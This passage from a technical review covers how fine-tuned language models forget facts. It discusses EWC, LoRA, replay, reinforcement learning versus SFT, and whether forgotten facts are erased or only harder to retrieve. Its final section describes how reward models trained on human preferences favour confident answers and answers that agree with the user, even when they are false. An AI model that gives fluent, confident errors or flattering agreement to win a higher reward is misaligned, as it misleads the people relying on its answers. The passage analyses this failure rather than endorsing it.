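Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, use this derivation as an intuition for why forgetting happens. It has an awkward feature in their own experiments, where the model learned the old facts almost perfectly before moving on. The old gradient is then close to zero, and the formula predicts almost no damage from the first step. The damage comes as the steps add up to a larger change $\Delta$, and it depends on how sharply the old loss curves upward in that direction:

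$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. A large change can be harmless if it runs along directions in which the old loss is flat.

### Memorising one set of facts after another

Chen, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 facts it could not already recall, until it answered every question correctly. The facts came from PopQA or TriviaQA, or were pairs of random eight-character strings, which no model could have been trained on before. The researchers then trained the model on a different dataset and tested it again on the original facts. The table shows how many it still got right.

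| Later training data | Random strings | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (facts) | 2.1% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| EntityQuestions (facts) | 17.4% | 57.8% | 40.5% |
| WebQA (facts) | 33.8% | 72.5% | 68.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24.4% | 19.0% | 9.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 92.4% | 87.6% |
| UltraChat (conversations) | 66.6% | 48.5% | 67.6% |

Chen, Geng and colleagues conclude that a model forgets the most facts when it is next trained on a second set of facts, and the averages support this. The model kept an average of 39.8% of the TriviaQA answers after training on further facts, compared with 57.9% after training on chat, code and mathematics. But GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, caused more forgetting of the TriviaQA facts than any of the fact datasets except LAMA, while MATH caused very little. Whether the later data contains facts therefore does not reliably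 predict how much a model will forget.

Retention also depends on the model. After fine-tuning on the three fact datasets in the table, Mistral 7B kept about 83% of both the PopQA and the TriviaQA facts, but only 15% of the random strings. The models had learned these facts in a short round of fine-tuning, but facts from pretraining, which have usually appeared in many contexts, may be less easily forgotten.

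### Writing twenty facts in a row

A regularly updated model would go through many more than two stages. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one at a time, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next.

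They compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement of a fact in two fixed formats. The other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The test questions were new, and some required the model to use the fact, such as working out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. After training on the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen facts correctly, and the model trained on varied examples answered 46%. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

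To test whether varied examples help by storing each fact more securely, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact into a model, then ten others, choosing the kind of data separately for the first fact and the later ones. They repeated this for 24 first facts. The table shows final accuracy on the first fact.

| Training data for the first fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
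|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the first fact by 37.6 points on average, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference. Retention thus depended on how much the later training disrupted the model, and hardly at all on how well the model had learned the first fact.

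Training repeatedly on a single sentence seems to make the model produce that sentence in answer to unrelated questions. When the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, 68.8% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it was taught later. O'Neill and colleagues also point out that repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did in the same number of steps, so the size of the change may explain part of the difference.

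Even with the better method, which used varied examples, the model's average score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly mathematics and MMLU, fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after it learned twenty facts. A developer would not accept that loss to add so few facts. However, the facts were unusual because most of them contradicted what the model had already learned about the world.

### Penalties on weight change

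Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the old task. Wang, Shang and colleagues argue in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) that such penalties only postpone forgetting. They analysed a one-layer transformer in which every token of a question adds to the score of each possible answer. Training moves these scores toward values that reflect how often the token and the answer occur together in the current data. If that data contains only new facts, the scores end up reflecting only those facts, whatever the model knew before.

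A penalty can in principle change this endpoint. Suppose the old facts need a certain weight to be 0 and the new facts need it to be 1. With importance $\omega$ and penalty strength $k$, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 + \tfrac{k\omega}{2}\,\theta^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } \theta = \frac{1}{1 + k\omega}$$

With $k = 1$ and an importance of 1, the weight stops halfway, at 0.5. With an importance of 0.01, it moves to 0.99, nearly erasing the old value. Wang and colleagues argue that old knowledge about a token survives only if every weight connected to it counts as important, which they consider unrealistic for a model that stores many facts. In their experiments with invented biographies, EWC slowed forgetting at first, but the model ended up in the same state as without it.

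A stronger penalty is no way out, because it also holds back the new facts, as Kaplan and colleagues found.

Chen, Geng and colleagues compared EWC with other remedies after the model had trained on LAMA, EntityQuestions or WebQA. The figures are averages over the three datasets.

| Remedy | Random strings kept | PopQA facts kept | TriviaQA facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 46.0% | 37.8% |
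| KL penalty on changes in the output | 17.5% | 40.7% | 38.9% |
| EWC | 27.3% | 52.1% | 48.9% |
| LoRA | 57.8% | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| Mixing in unrelated text (REMIX) | 67.4% | 85.7% | 88.4% |

It is surprising that the KL penalty failed, because a similar penalty was by far the best remedy in Kaplan and colleagues' comparison. It probably worked there because half of their training questions concerned known facts, so the penalty preserved the model's old answers on questions like the ones they later tested. Here the second stage contained only new facts, and a penalty computed on those questions did little to preserve answers to the old ones.

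### Low-rank adapters

LoRA does well in this table, but the table covers only the old facts, and a method can preserve them by learning less of the new material. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) describes this tradeoff.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, found that training even a very small adapter on new facts can make a model lose many facts it already knew. They used LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible, to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between 1 and 3,000 new facts. Before and after training, they used a version of the SliCK test to sort 21,036 questions by how often the model answered them correctly. The model learned up to 500 facts almost perfectly. But after learning only 10, it never correctly answered 409 of the 2,732 questions it had always got right before. Over the ten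 passes through the test questions, two of the versions trained on 10 new facts answered "Alençon" 9,393 times.

The model also stopped declining to answer. Before training, it declined 3,189 questions, about 15% of the total. Training on one new fact cut that number to 758, and training on ten cut it to zero. Every training example was a question with a direct answer, so this result fits the behaviour-cloning argument.

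Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing known facts into the training data, since this gave the best overall balance of facts gained and lost. But adding ten known facts for each new one also increased the number of questions that the model had always answered correctly before training and never did afterward. That number rose from 409 to 512 with 10 new facts, and from 314 to 618 with 100. The added examples made training eleven times as long, and the researchers used a high learning rate throughout, so the harm from the extra steps may have outweighed the benefit of the known facts.

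O'Neill and colleagues tried to improve on ordinary LoRA with O-LoRA, which pushes each new adapter to use different directions from earlier ones. This reduced the overlap between adapters by more than half. Accuracy on questions that required the model to use the earlier facts was 46.7% with O-LoRA and 44.4% with ordinary LoRA, too small a difference to establish a benefit. The overlap was already tiny with ordinary LoRA, so shared directions probably do not cause the forgetting in this setting.

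### Replaying old text

In Wang and colleagues' analysis, if a share $\alpha$ of the training data is new and the rest is replayed old data, the model converges on a mixture of the old associations, with weight $1-\alpha$, and the new ones, with weight $\alpha$. Old facts therefore remain part of the training target however long training lasts. The breadth of the replayed data matters as well as its quantity. Replaying one biography of every person preserved more knowledge than replaying two biographies of half the people, although the amount of text was similar.

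The need for breadth makes factual knowledge harder to preserve, because one fact seldom helps a model remember another. When Chen, Geng and colleagues mixed 10% of the original facts into later training on chat, code and mathematics, retention rose from 40.1% to 83.9%. The same amount of replay did not raise retention above 60% when the later data was also factual.

Their own method, REMIX, mixes in sequences of random words during the first stage and general web and reference text during the second, rather than old facts. It adds two such examples for every ordinary one, which roughly triples the amount of training. It also matters which text is added at which stage. With reference text in the first stage only, the model kept 8.8% of the TriviaQA facts after further factual training, compared with 39.8% with no mixing. REMIX barely helped when the model was later trained on GSM8K, raising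 the share of TriviaQA facts it kept from 9.4% to 12.5%. For Mistral 7B, which had forgotten little of TriviaQA, REMIX made retention slightly worse.

Most developers who fine-tune an open model do not have its original training data, but the model can generate a substitute. Wang and colleagues' method, STOC, picks the snippets of new text that receive the most attention in the model and has the old model continue them, so that the continuations contain old facts on related subjects. They tested it on Pythia-160M, a very small model, with biographies of invented people. When half of the training data was generated text, the model got the first token of the answer right for 55.9% of the old facts, compared with 19.0% when they chose the snippets at random. It learned the new facts roughly as well either way. With only 10% generated text, the figure for STOC dropped to 22.0%.

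They also trained two larger models on a billion tokens of legal text. The smaller one scored 22.5% on the non-legal parts of MMLU without replay and 40.2% with STOC. MMLU questions have four options, so 22.5% is no better than guessing. Without replay, the model also did no better than guessing on the legal questions (24.4%), though it would have done well on them if it had only swapped general knowledge for legal knowledge. The training probably damaged its ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all, and replay restored some of that ability.

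*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ding and Wang, 2025) used self-generated instructions with a much larger model, Llama 3 70B Instruct. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model wrote 100,000 plausible requests. Three models then answered the requests and chose the best answers. After training on a mix of 17% medical data and 83% replay, the model averaged 39.2% on four general benchmarks, compared with 39.0% before. When public instruction datasets replaced the generated one, the average was 35.9% to 38.8%. These benchmarks mostly test reasoning and instruction following. The paper does not report a run on medical data alone, so its results don't show how much forgetting the replay prevented.

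### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

The remedies so far modify SFT. Several research groups have found that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers causes much less forgetting than SFT, even without a remedy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings for each method and compared the best tradeoffs each method reached between learning the new skill and keeping older ones. As SFT improved the new skill, the average score on six benchmarks of older skills fell, most steeply when the model was trained on mathematics. The average hardly changed with reinforcement learning.

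Two of the six benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, depend partly on facts. The others test common sense, instruction following and coding, and none of them checks whether the model still recalls particular facts. During reinforcement learning, the larger Olmo 3 Think model did get worse at PopQA, which tests recall.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal explain the difference by how far training moves the model's outputs. They propose that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

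$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

This would be convenient for developers, who could measure it during training without any data from the old tasks.

To test the idea thoroughly, they used a small network that labels images of digits. They accepted any even digit as a correct answer for an even image, so many different outputs were equally good. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. Measures of how much the weights changed accounted for 34% to 58%, which agrees with the modest results of weight penalties on facts. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

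Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because it trains on answers the model already gives. Suppose a request has two correct answers. The model gives answer A 40% of the time, answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. If training removes the wrong answers and leaves the rest in proportion, the model ends up giving A 80% of the time and B 20%. Its divergence from the starting model is

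$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

If an expert always writes B, SFT pushes the model toward giving B every time, and the divergence is $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$. Both models are always right, but the second has moved much further. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that keeping only the correct samples gives the closest distribution to the original among all those that are always right. Under some simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning converges on the closest solution too. (The proof measures the divergence of the new model from the old one, as in this example. The reverse direction, in the formula above, predicted forgetting slightly better.)

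If this is right, SFT should forget little when its training answers are close to what the model would have produced. In the digit experiment, the researchers worked out which correct labels required the smallest change, and SFT on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning. They also ruled out the alternative explanation that reinforcement learning benefits from penalising wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, a version that learned only from the model's own correct answers did about as well as the full method, while a method that penalised wrong answers from another model did about as badly as SFT.

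Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They also tested whether the explicit KL penalty in many reinforcement learning methods explains the result. Removing it made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

Their most practical finding is that SFT causes substantially less forgetting when the model generates new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, which takes much less compute than sampling at every step. Training on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, because the model soon differs from the version that wrote them. The tasks were instruction following, arithmetic and MMLU, so this is again mainly evidence about skills.

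### Doubts about the KL explanation

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a counterexample in which reinforcement learning preserved more of the old task than SFT, although its outputs had moved further from the starting model in KL divergence. SFT had reorganised more of the attention heads the model used for the old task. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that a model has kept its abilities, though one such case does not overturn a statistical relationship between KL divergence and forgetting that left 29% of the variation in language models unexplained.

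The theoretical results also depend on the target each method trains toward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour and proves that SFT on new data alone drives the share of old behaviour to zero. Its version of reinforcement learning preserves the old behaviour, but the target there already includes that behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that such comparisons reflect the choice of target as well as the training objective. The results are also sensitive to how the model is represented. When Chen, Razin and colleagues used a single bell curve instead of two in their simulation, the version corresponding to SFT forgot slightly less.

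*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) raises a more practical objection, and its subtitle claims that SFT forgets far less than people think. Many researchers use one fixed recipe for SFT or choose the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task, without regard to forgetting. The paper cites Lin and colleagues, who found that smaller learning rates could reduce the loss of general abilities while the model learned the new task about as well. But Chen, Razin and colleagues had found that a smaller learning rate reduced forgetting without ever reaching the same performance on the new task, though they tried only two learning rates. The objection is weaker against *RL's Razor*, which compared the best tradeoffs from dozens of runs. It is still unclear how much of the published gap would remain if everyone tuned SFT for retention.

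### On-policy training on new facts

Reinforcement learning has another advantage in these comparisons, largely unrelated to its method, because it teaches the model almost no new facts. A correct-answer reward can only reinforce an answer the model sometimes gives, so it cannot teach a fact the model never produces. Forgetting rises with the number of new facts a model learns, so a model trained this way should forget little.

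Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tried to get around this limit. Their method uses two copies of the model. The teacher sees the question together with an expert's answer, and the student sees only the question. The student writes its own response, and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x, c)\bigr)$$

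where $x$ is the question and $c$ is the expert's answer. (In practice they got better results with the two distributions swapped.) The text is on-policy because the student writes it, but the teacher can pass on information that the student lacks. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, by contrast, trains on given answers.

The teacher has to produce the right answer without behaving too differently from the original model. On software-tool tasks, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when given the expert's answer. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same answers.

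The researchers also tested their method on new facts, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. They report that the model learned more and forgot substantially less with their method than with SFT, for both skills and the disaster articles. However, the disaster questions cover only new facts, so they don't measure how many old facts the model kept.

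O'Neill and colleagues tested more directly whether a model keeps earlier facts, using twenty invented facts, and their results only partly support on-policy training. They used a similar teacher, which saw the new fact in its prompt. When the teacher wrote the training answers, the student got 13% of the questions about earlier facts right at the end. When the student wrote them, it got 27% or 31% right, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. But ordinary SFT on the varied examples reached 46%. The final scores don't separate facts the student lost from facts it never learned well, so some of that gap may come from weaker initial learning.

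## Whether forgotten facts are erased or only harder to retrieve

When researchers report that a model has forgotten a fact, they have usually seen it give a wrong answer to a question it used to get right. This shows only that another answer now scores higher. In the two-dimensional memory described earlier, learning about Bergadena made Greece the answer for Milan, but Italy was a close second, so a small change could bring the right answer back. A memory that had never stored anything about Milan might also answer Greece, but it would have no stored fact to recover.

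Researchers can look for a fact that a model seems to have forgotten by changing the prompt, sampling many answers, examining the model's probabilities or internal states, giving it time to reason, or retraining it on other facts it once knew. All of these tests find facts that a plain question misses, but they can also make a model appear to know facts it doesn't. The results suggest that fine-tuning makes many facts harder to retrieve before it erases them, though the clearest evidence comes from small models and facts about invented people.

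### Changing the prompt

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) suggested in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that fine-tuning makes a model too likely to treat a prompt as calling for the task it was fine-tuned on. O'Neill and colleagues report that, in this study, the old behaviour returned when prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data. If rewording a prompt recovers a lost fact without supplying the answer, the fact must still be in the weights, because a prompt doesn't change them.

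*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that was trained on several tasks in turn and then asked how two sentences were related. The right answer was "entailment", but the model answered "Health and Wellness", a label from a different task. Adding a meaningless string of text to the prompt restored the correct answer. Such strings recovered about 90% of the lost answers across tasks.

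However, the researchers found these strings with an automated search for text that made the right answer, or part of the reasoning behind it, more likely. A long enough search might find strings that produce the right answer even from a model that had never learned the task. To rule this out, they would need to run the same search on such a model. The experiment also tested tasks, some with only a few possible answers, so it provides little evidence about single facts.

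### Reading probabilities and internal states

A model that no longer states a fact may still give it a higher probability than it did before learning it. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with invented facts they had taught Qwen3-4B one at a time. In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact after the twentieth round. They measured the log-probability of a sentence stating the fact in each case, and the median case kept 69% of the increase that training had originally produced.

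This sounds like more than it is because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose training raises the probability of a sentence from one in ten billion to one in ten, and 69% of the increase on the log scale remains. The probability is then about one in 6,000, which is over a million times higher than before training but about 600 times lower than just after it. Some of the remaining increase may also reflect the wording of the sentence. O'Neill and colleagues say they have not shown that anyone could recover these facts.

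A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read an answer from a model's internal states. If it succeeds where the model fails, the states may contain information that the model isn't using, or the probe may have learned to guess, for example by inferring a person's birthplace from the style of their name. Running the same probe on a model that never saw the facts would show how much of the probe's success comes from guessing.

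Research on model editing, which changes weights directly to replace a fact, also suggests that facts can survive apparent deletion. O'Neill and colleagues cite Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024), who recovered supposedly deleted facts by examining hidden states and rephrasing questions. They also cite Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), who masked less than 10% of the edited weights and reversed over 70% of the edits they tested.

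### Retraining on other old facts

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions about those people until it answered almost all the questions correctly. They next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell to about 10%.

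To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each one for a single pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps answered nearly 100% correctly, and the copy from the end of training 96%. They call the apparent loss "spurious forgetting". They think the model had kept the facts but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply them to the questions.

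The test questions have to be different from the retraining questions, because otherwise the retraining could simply teach the model the answers again. Even then, the model may learn patterns that help it guess, though patterns alone are unlikely to produce 96% accuracy on facts about invented people. The retraining used half of the questions about 100,000 people, so the experiment doesn't show that a few reminders would be enough. In another experiment by the same researchers, ten examples restored a chat model's refusals of harmful requests from 0% to about 99%, but refusing is one general behaviour rather than a large set of separate facts.

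Dang and colleagues' KnownPatch improved recall of one attribute using a few known facts about other attributes, which suggests that far less data can sometimes be enough.

Zheng and colleagues traced much of the problem to the bottom layers of the network. When they froze some of these layers while the model learned about the new people, accuracy on the original questions was up to 44%, compared with 11% after ordinary fine-tuning. Replaying 20% of the old data kept accuracy at 77%. The model learned almost all of the new facts in every case. Since retraining had recovered 96%, freezing probably left about half of the facts stored but hard to retrieve.

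### How one shift can hide many facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* that old facts can come back while a model trains only on new ones. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B, with six facts about each person, such as a birthplace and an employer. They randomly assigned half of the possible answers to each group, so no one in A had the same birthplace as anyone in B. They then trained the model only on 500 new people.

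When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model slowly got worse at recalling facts about both groups. When the answers came only from B's half, its accuracy on A fell to 12% within about 50 steps. Accuracy rose again as the model learned the new facts, then slowly declined. In a version with feed-forward layers, which most language models have, accuracy on A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and later declined to 75%.

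When the model without feed-forward layers recalled only 12% of A's facts, it still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of A's facts. Suppose the model is asked about someone born in Boston, and it scores Boston 5, Denver, also in A's half, 2, and Lyon, in B's half, 1. If training on the new people raises every answer in B's half by 6, Lyon scores 7 and becomes the model's answer. But Boston still leads Denver by 3, so subtracting 6 from B's half makes Boston the answer again, and the same subtraction would work for every other person in A. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the scores for each kind of fact, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

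They explain the collapse with an associative memory much like the one described earlier. Questions about birthplaces share most of their wording, so each key has a part common to all facts and a part of its own:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the common part, $e_i$ is the part specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. The specific parts are nearly at right angles to each other, so any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$. Training on new facts therefore moves the internal state $h_a$ of every old fact in about the same way:

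$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the loss on the new facts with respect to their internal states. If all the new answers are in one half, the gradients agree in pushing the model toward that half, and their average is large. If the answers are in both halves, the gradients largely cancel out.

The recovery depends on normalization, a step in every transformer that rescales internal states. In the simplified memory, it gives them all the same length. Let $s$ be the size of the common shift and $\sigma$ the size of the part specific to one fact. After rescaling, the specific part is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = 1$, it shrinks to 45% of its original size as $s$ grows from 0 to 2. This is useful at first, because the specific parts for the new people still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the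 right ones, the shift gets in the way and training reduces it. Leaving out a factor that is always positive, the shift changes as

$$\frac{ds}{dt} \propto \sigma\,\gamma_{\text{shared}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{specific}}$$

$\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{specific}}$ measure how strongly the shared direction and the specific parts, respectively, favour the right answers to the new questions over the model's current predictions. Early in training, $\gamma_{\text{specific}}$ is negative and the shift grows. Later, $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ is close to zero and $\gamma_{\text{specific}}$ is positive, so the shift shrinks and the old facts return. When Palit and colleagues removed normalization from the simplified memory, the old facts never returned.

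The slow decline comes instead from small changes specific to each old fact, which accumulate rather than reverse. When the simplified memory got one of A's facts wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact. This fits the interference that Kaplan and colleagues described. Half of the training questions in their main experiment concerned known facts, which should have limited any shared shift, so much of the forgetting they measured may be of this lasting kind.

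Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, on 422 real facts, and it recalled 87% of them. They trained it either on facts about 250 invented people or on the manufacturers of real products, again with new answers that did not overlap with the old ones. To undo the common shift, they removed the largest component of the change in each weight matrix.

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled, before → after the edit | New facts recalled, before → after the edit |
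|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% → 77% | 3% → 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% → 70% | 90% → 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% → 88% | 46% → 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% → 79% | 100% → 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size made no difference. The edit partly undoes the training, and undoing all of it would trivially restore every old fact. But the edit left the model with more old facts than it had at the point in ordinary training when it knew as many new ones. With the products, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and 66% of the new ones. When ordinary training had reached 66% on the new facts, the model recalled only 72% of the old ones.

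Without the edit, the model recovered some old facts after learning about the invented people, but none after learning about the products. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's name hints at its maker, as a car's name suggests a carmaker. In their view, the common shift then keeps helping with the new facts, so training never reduces it. But the two sets of facts differ in other ways too, and Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model. A shift toward new answers also would not explain the collapse Zheng and colleagues saw if the answers about the new people in that experiment came from the same pool as the answers about the old ones.

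### Facts that were always hard to reach

Some facts are hard to retrieve even if fine-tuning has done nothing to hide them. One way to find them is to ask the same question many times. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of giving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A right answer among many samples may be a lucky guess. A model that picks a birth year at random from 50 plausible ones has an 87% chance of naming the right one at least once in 100 attempts. Failing every time doesn't prove that the fact is missing either, since a model that gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts on average will usually not give it in 100. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) reported that models can encode a fact and still fail to produce it after large-scale sampling.

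In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning helps models find the right answer. They gave 1,000 questions from each of two datasets to three models that can run with reasoning on or off, and sampled up to 100 answers per question. They chose the questions in one dataset from types with many possible answers, to limit lucky guesses. Every model found the right answer to more questions with reasoning on, and Qwen3-32B found nearly twice as many on one dataset. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that reasoning mostly helped with recall.

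Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 20.6% right on a single attempt without reasoning. It got 26.2% right when "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, replaced its reasoning, and 27.9% with ordinary reasoning. Over many attempts, the meaningless text helped less than real reasoning.

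The rest seems to come from recalling related facts. The model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal only after listing the earlier kings. The researchers extracted such facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and put the remaining ones in a prompt with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit.

Reasoning can lead a model to the right answer through recall, deduction or a good guess, and Calderon and colleagues found evidence that recall matters more. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts the models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 41.4% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly when all the facts in its reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one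 was false. Differences in question difficulty explain part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

Reversed questions also show how much retrieval depends on how a question is asked. When GPT-5 had encoded a fact, it directly recalled the answer 82.9% of the time in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four options, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on the reversed questions. Multiple choice makes guessing and eliminating options easier, though this should help in both directions.

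None of these experiments compared a model before and after fine-tuning, so they don't show what caused the failures. Calderon and colleagues mention new facts learned in post-training as one possible cause.

Post-training can also improve retrieval. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. Telling them to think step by step improved their recall, although they need no such prompt for mathematics or coding. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to factual questions then taught models to use their stored knowledge better, though some of the improvement could come from guessing more often. Olmo 3 Think, by contrast, got worse at PopQA during reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other tasks. The results may differ because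 the training rewarded different things.

### Choosing a remedy

If a model never learned a fact, reasoning and reinforcement learning are unlikely to supply it. Developers can include the fact in pretraining, give the model a document that contains it, or train the model to abstain from answering. They can also add the fact by fine-tuning, but this may damage the model's knowledge of other facts.

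If fine-tuning has hidden a fact, training on some other old facts may bring it back. In Palit and colleagues' simplified memory, replaying 16 of the 128 facts in group A raised the lowest accuracy on the rest from 17% to 50%. But it raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%, because replaying a few facts did little to stop the slow decline. Blocking the common shift completely prevented the collapse, yet the memory ended with slightly fewer old facts than without the block. Developers therefore can't judge a remedy by how well it prevents the first sharp drop. For lasting damage, they need broad replay or a method such as self-distillation during training, or they have to reteach the lost facts.

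Retraining a copy of the model on some of the old questions and testing it on others can show whether the forgotten facts are erased or only harder to retrieve. If accuracy on the other questions recovers, most of the facts are still there.

The simplest remedy for facts that were always hard to retrieve is to give the model more time to reason. But this takes a lot of computation and, as Calderon and colleagues point out, the model would have to detect which questions need it. Reinforcement learning on factual questions might make more of these facts retrievable with shorter reasoning. Checking the reasoning can also help. In *Thinking to Recall*, keeping only reasoning that contained recalled facts, all of them true, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

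A wrong answer is still a hallucination for the person who receives it, whether the fact was erased or is only harder to retrieve. Someone who asks where Milan is and gets the answer "Greece" can't see that the model ranked Italy a close second, and has no reason to try another prompt. If a model can't retrieve a fact when asked, it should answer "I don't know", even if the fact is still in its weights.

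## How rewards from human preferences favour fluent and confident errors

Suppose someone asks a model for an obscure chemist's birth date, which the model hasn't learned. It might answer "probably in the 1870s, but I'm not sure", which happens to be true, or "4 March 1881", which is false. If the people comparing the two answers prefer the precise date and don't check it, preference training will make the false answer more likely.

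Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the original form of preference training. There is good evidence that the scores it uses favour confident answers and answers that agree with the user. There is much weaker evidence that RLHF makes models less accurate, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

### From choices to a score

For a prompt $x$, call the answer that a rater prefers $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The model that learns to predict these choices, called the reward model, gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. Developers train it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

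$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

which is small when the reward model gives the preferred answer a clearly higher score. If the hedged answer about the chemist scores 1.0 and the confident one 1.5, the reward model predicts that raters will choose the confident one with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62% of the time. Truth affects the loss only through the raters' choices.

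### How training amplifies a preference

The next step trains the language model $\pi$ to produce answers with high scores while staying close to the model $\pi_0$ it started from, which has usually been through SFT:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

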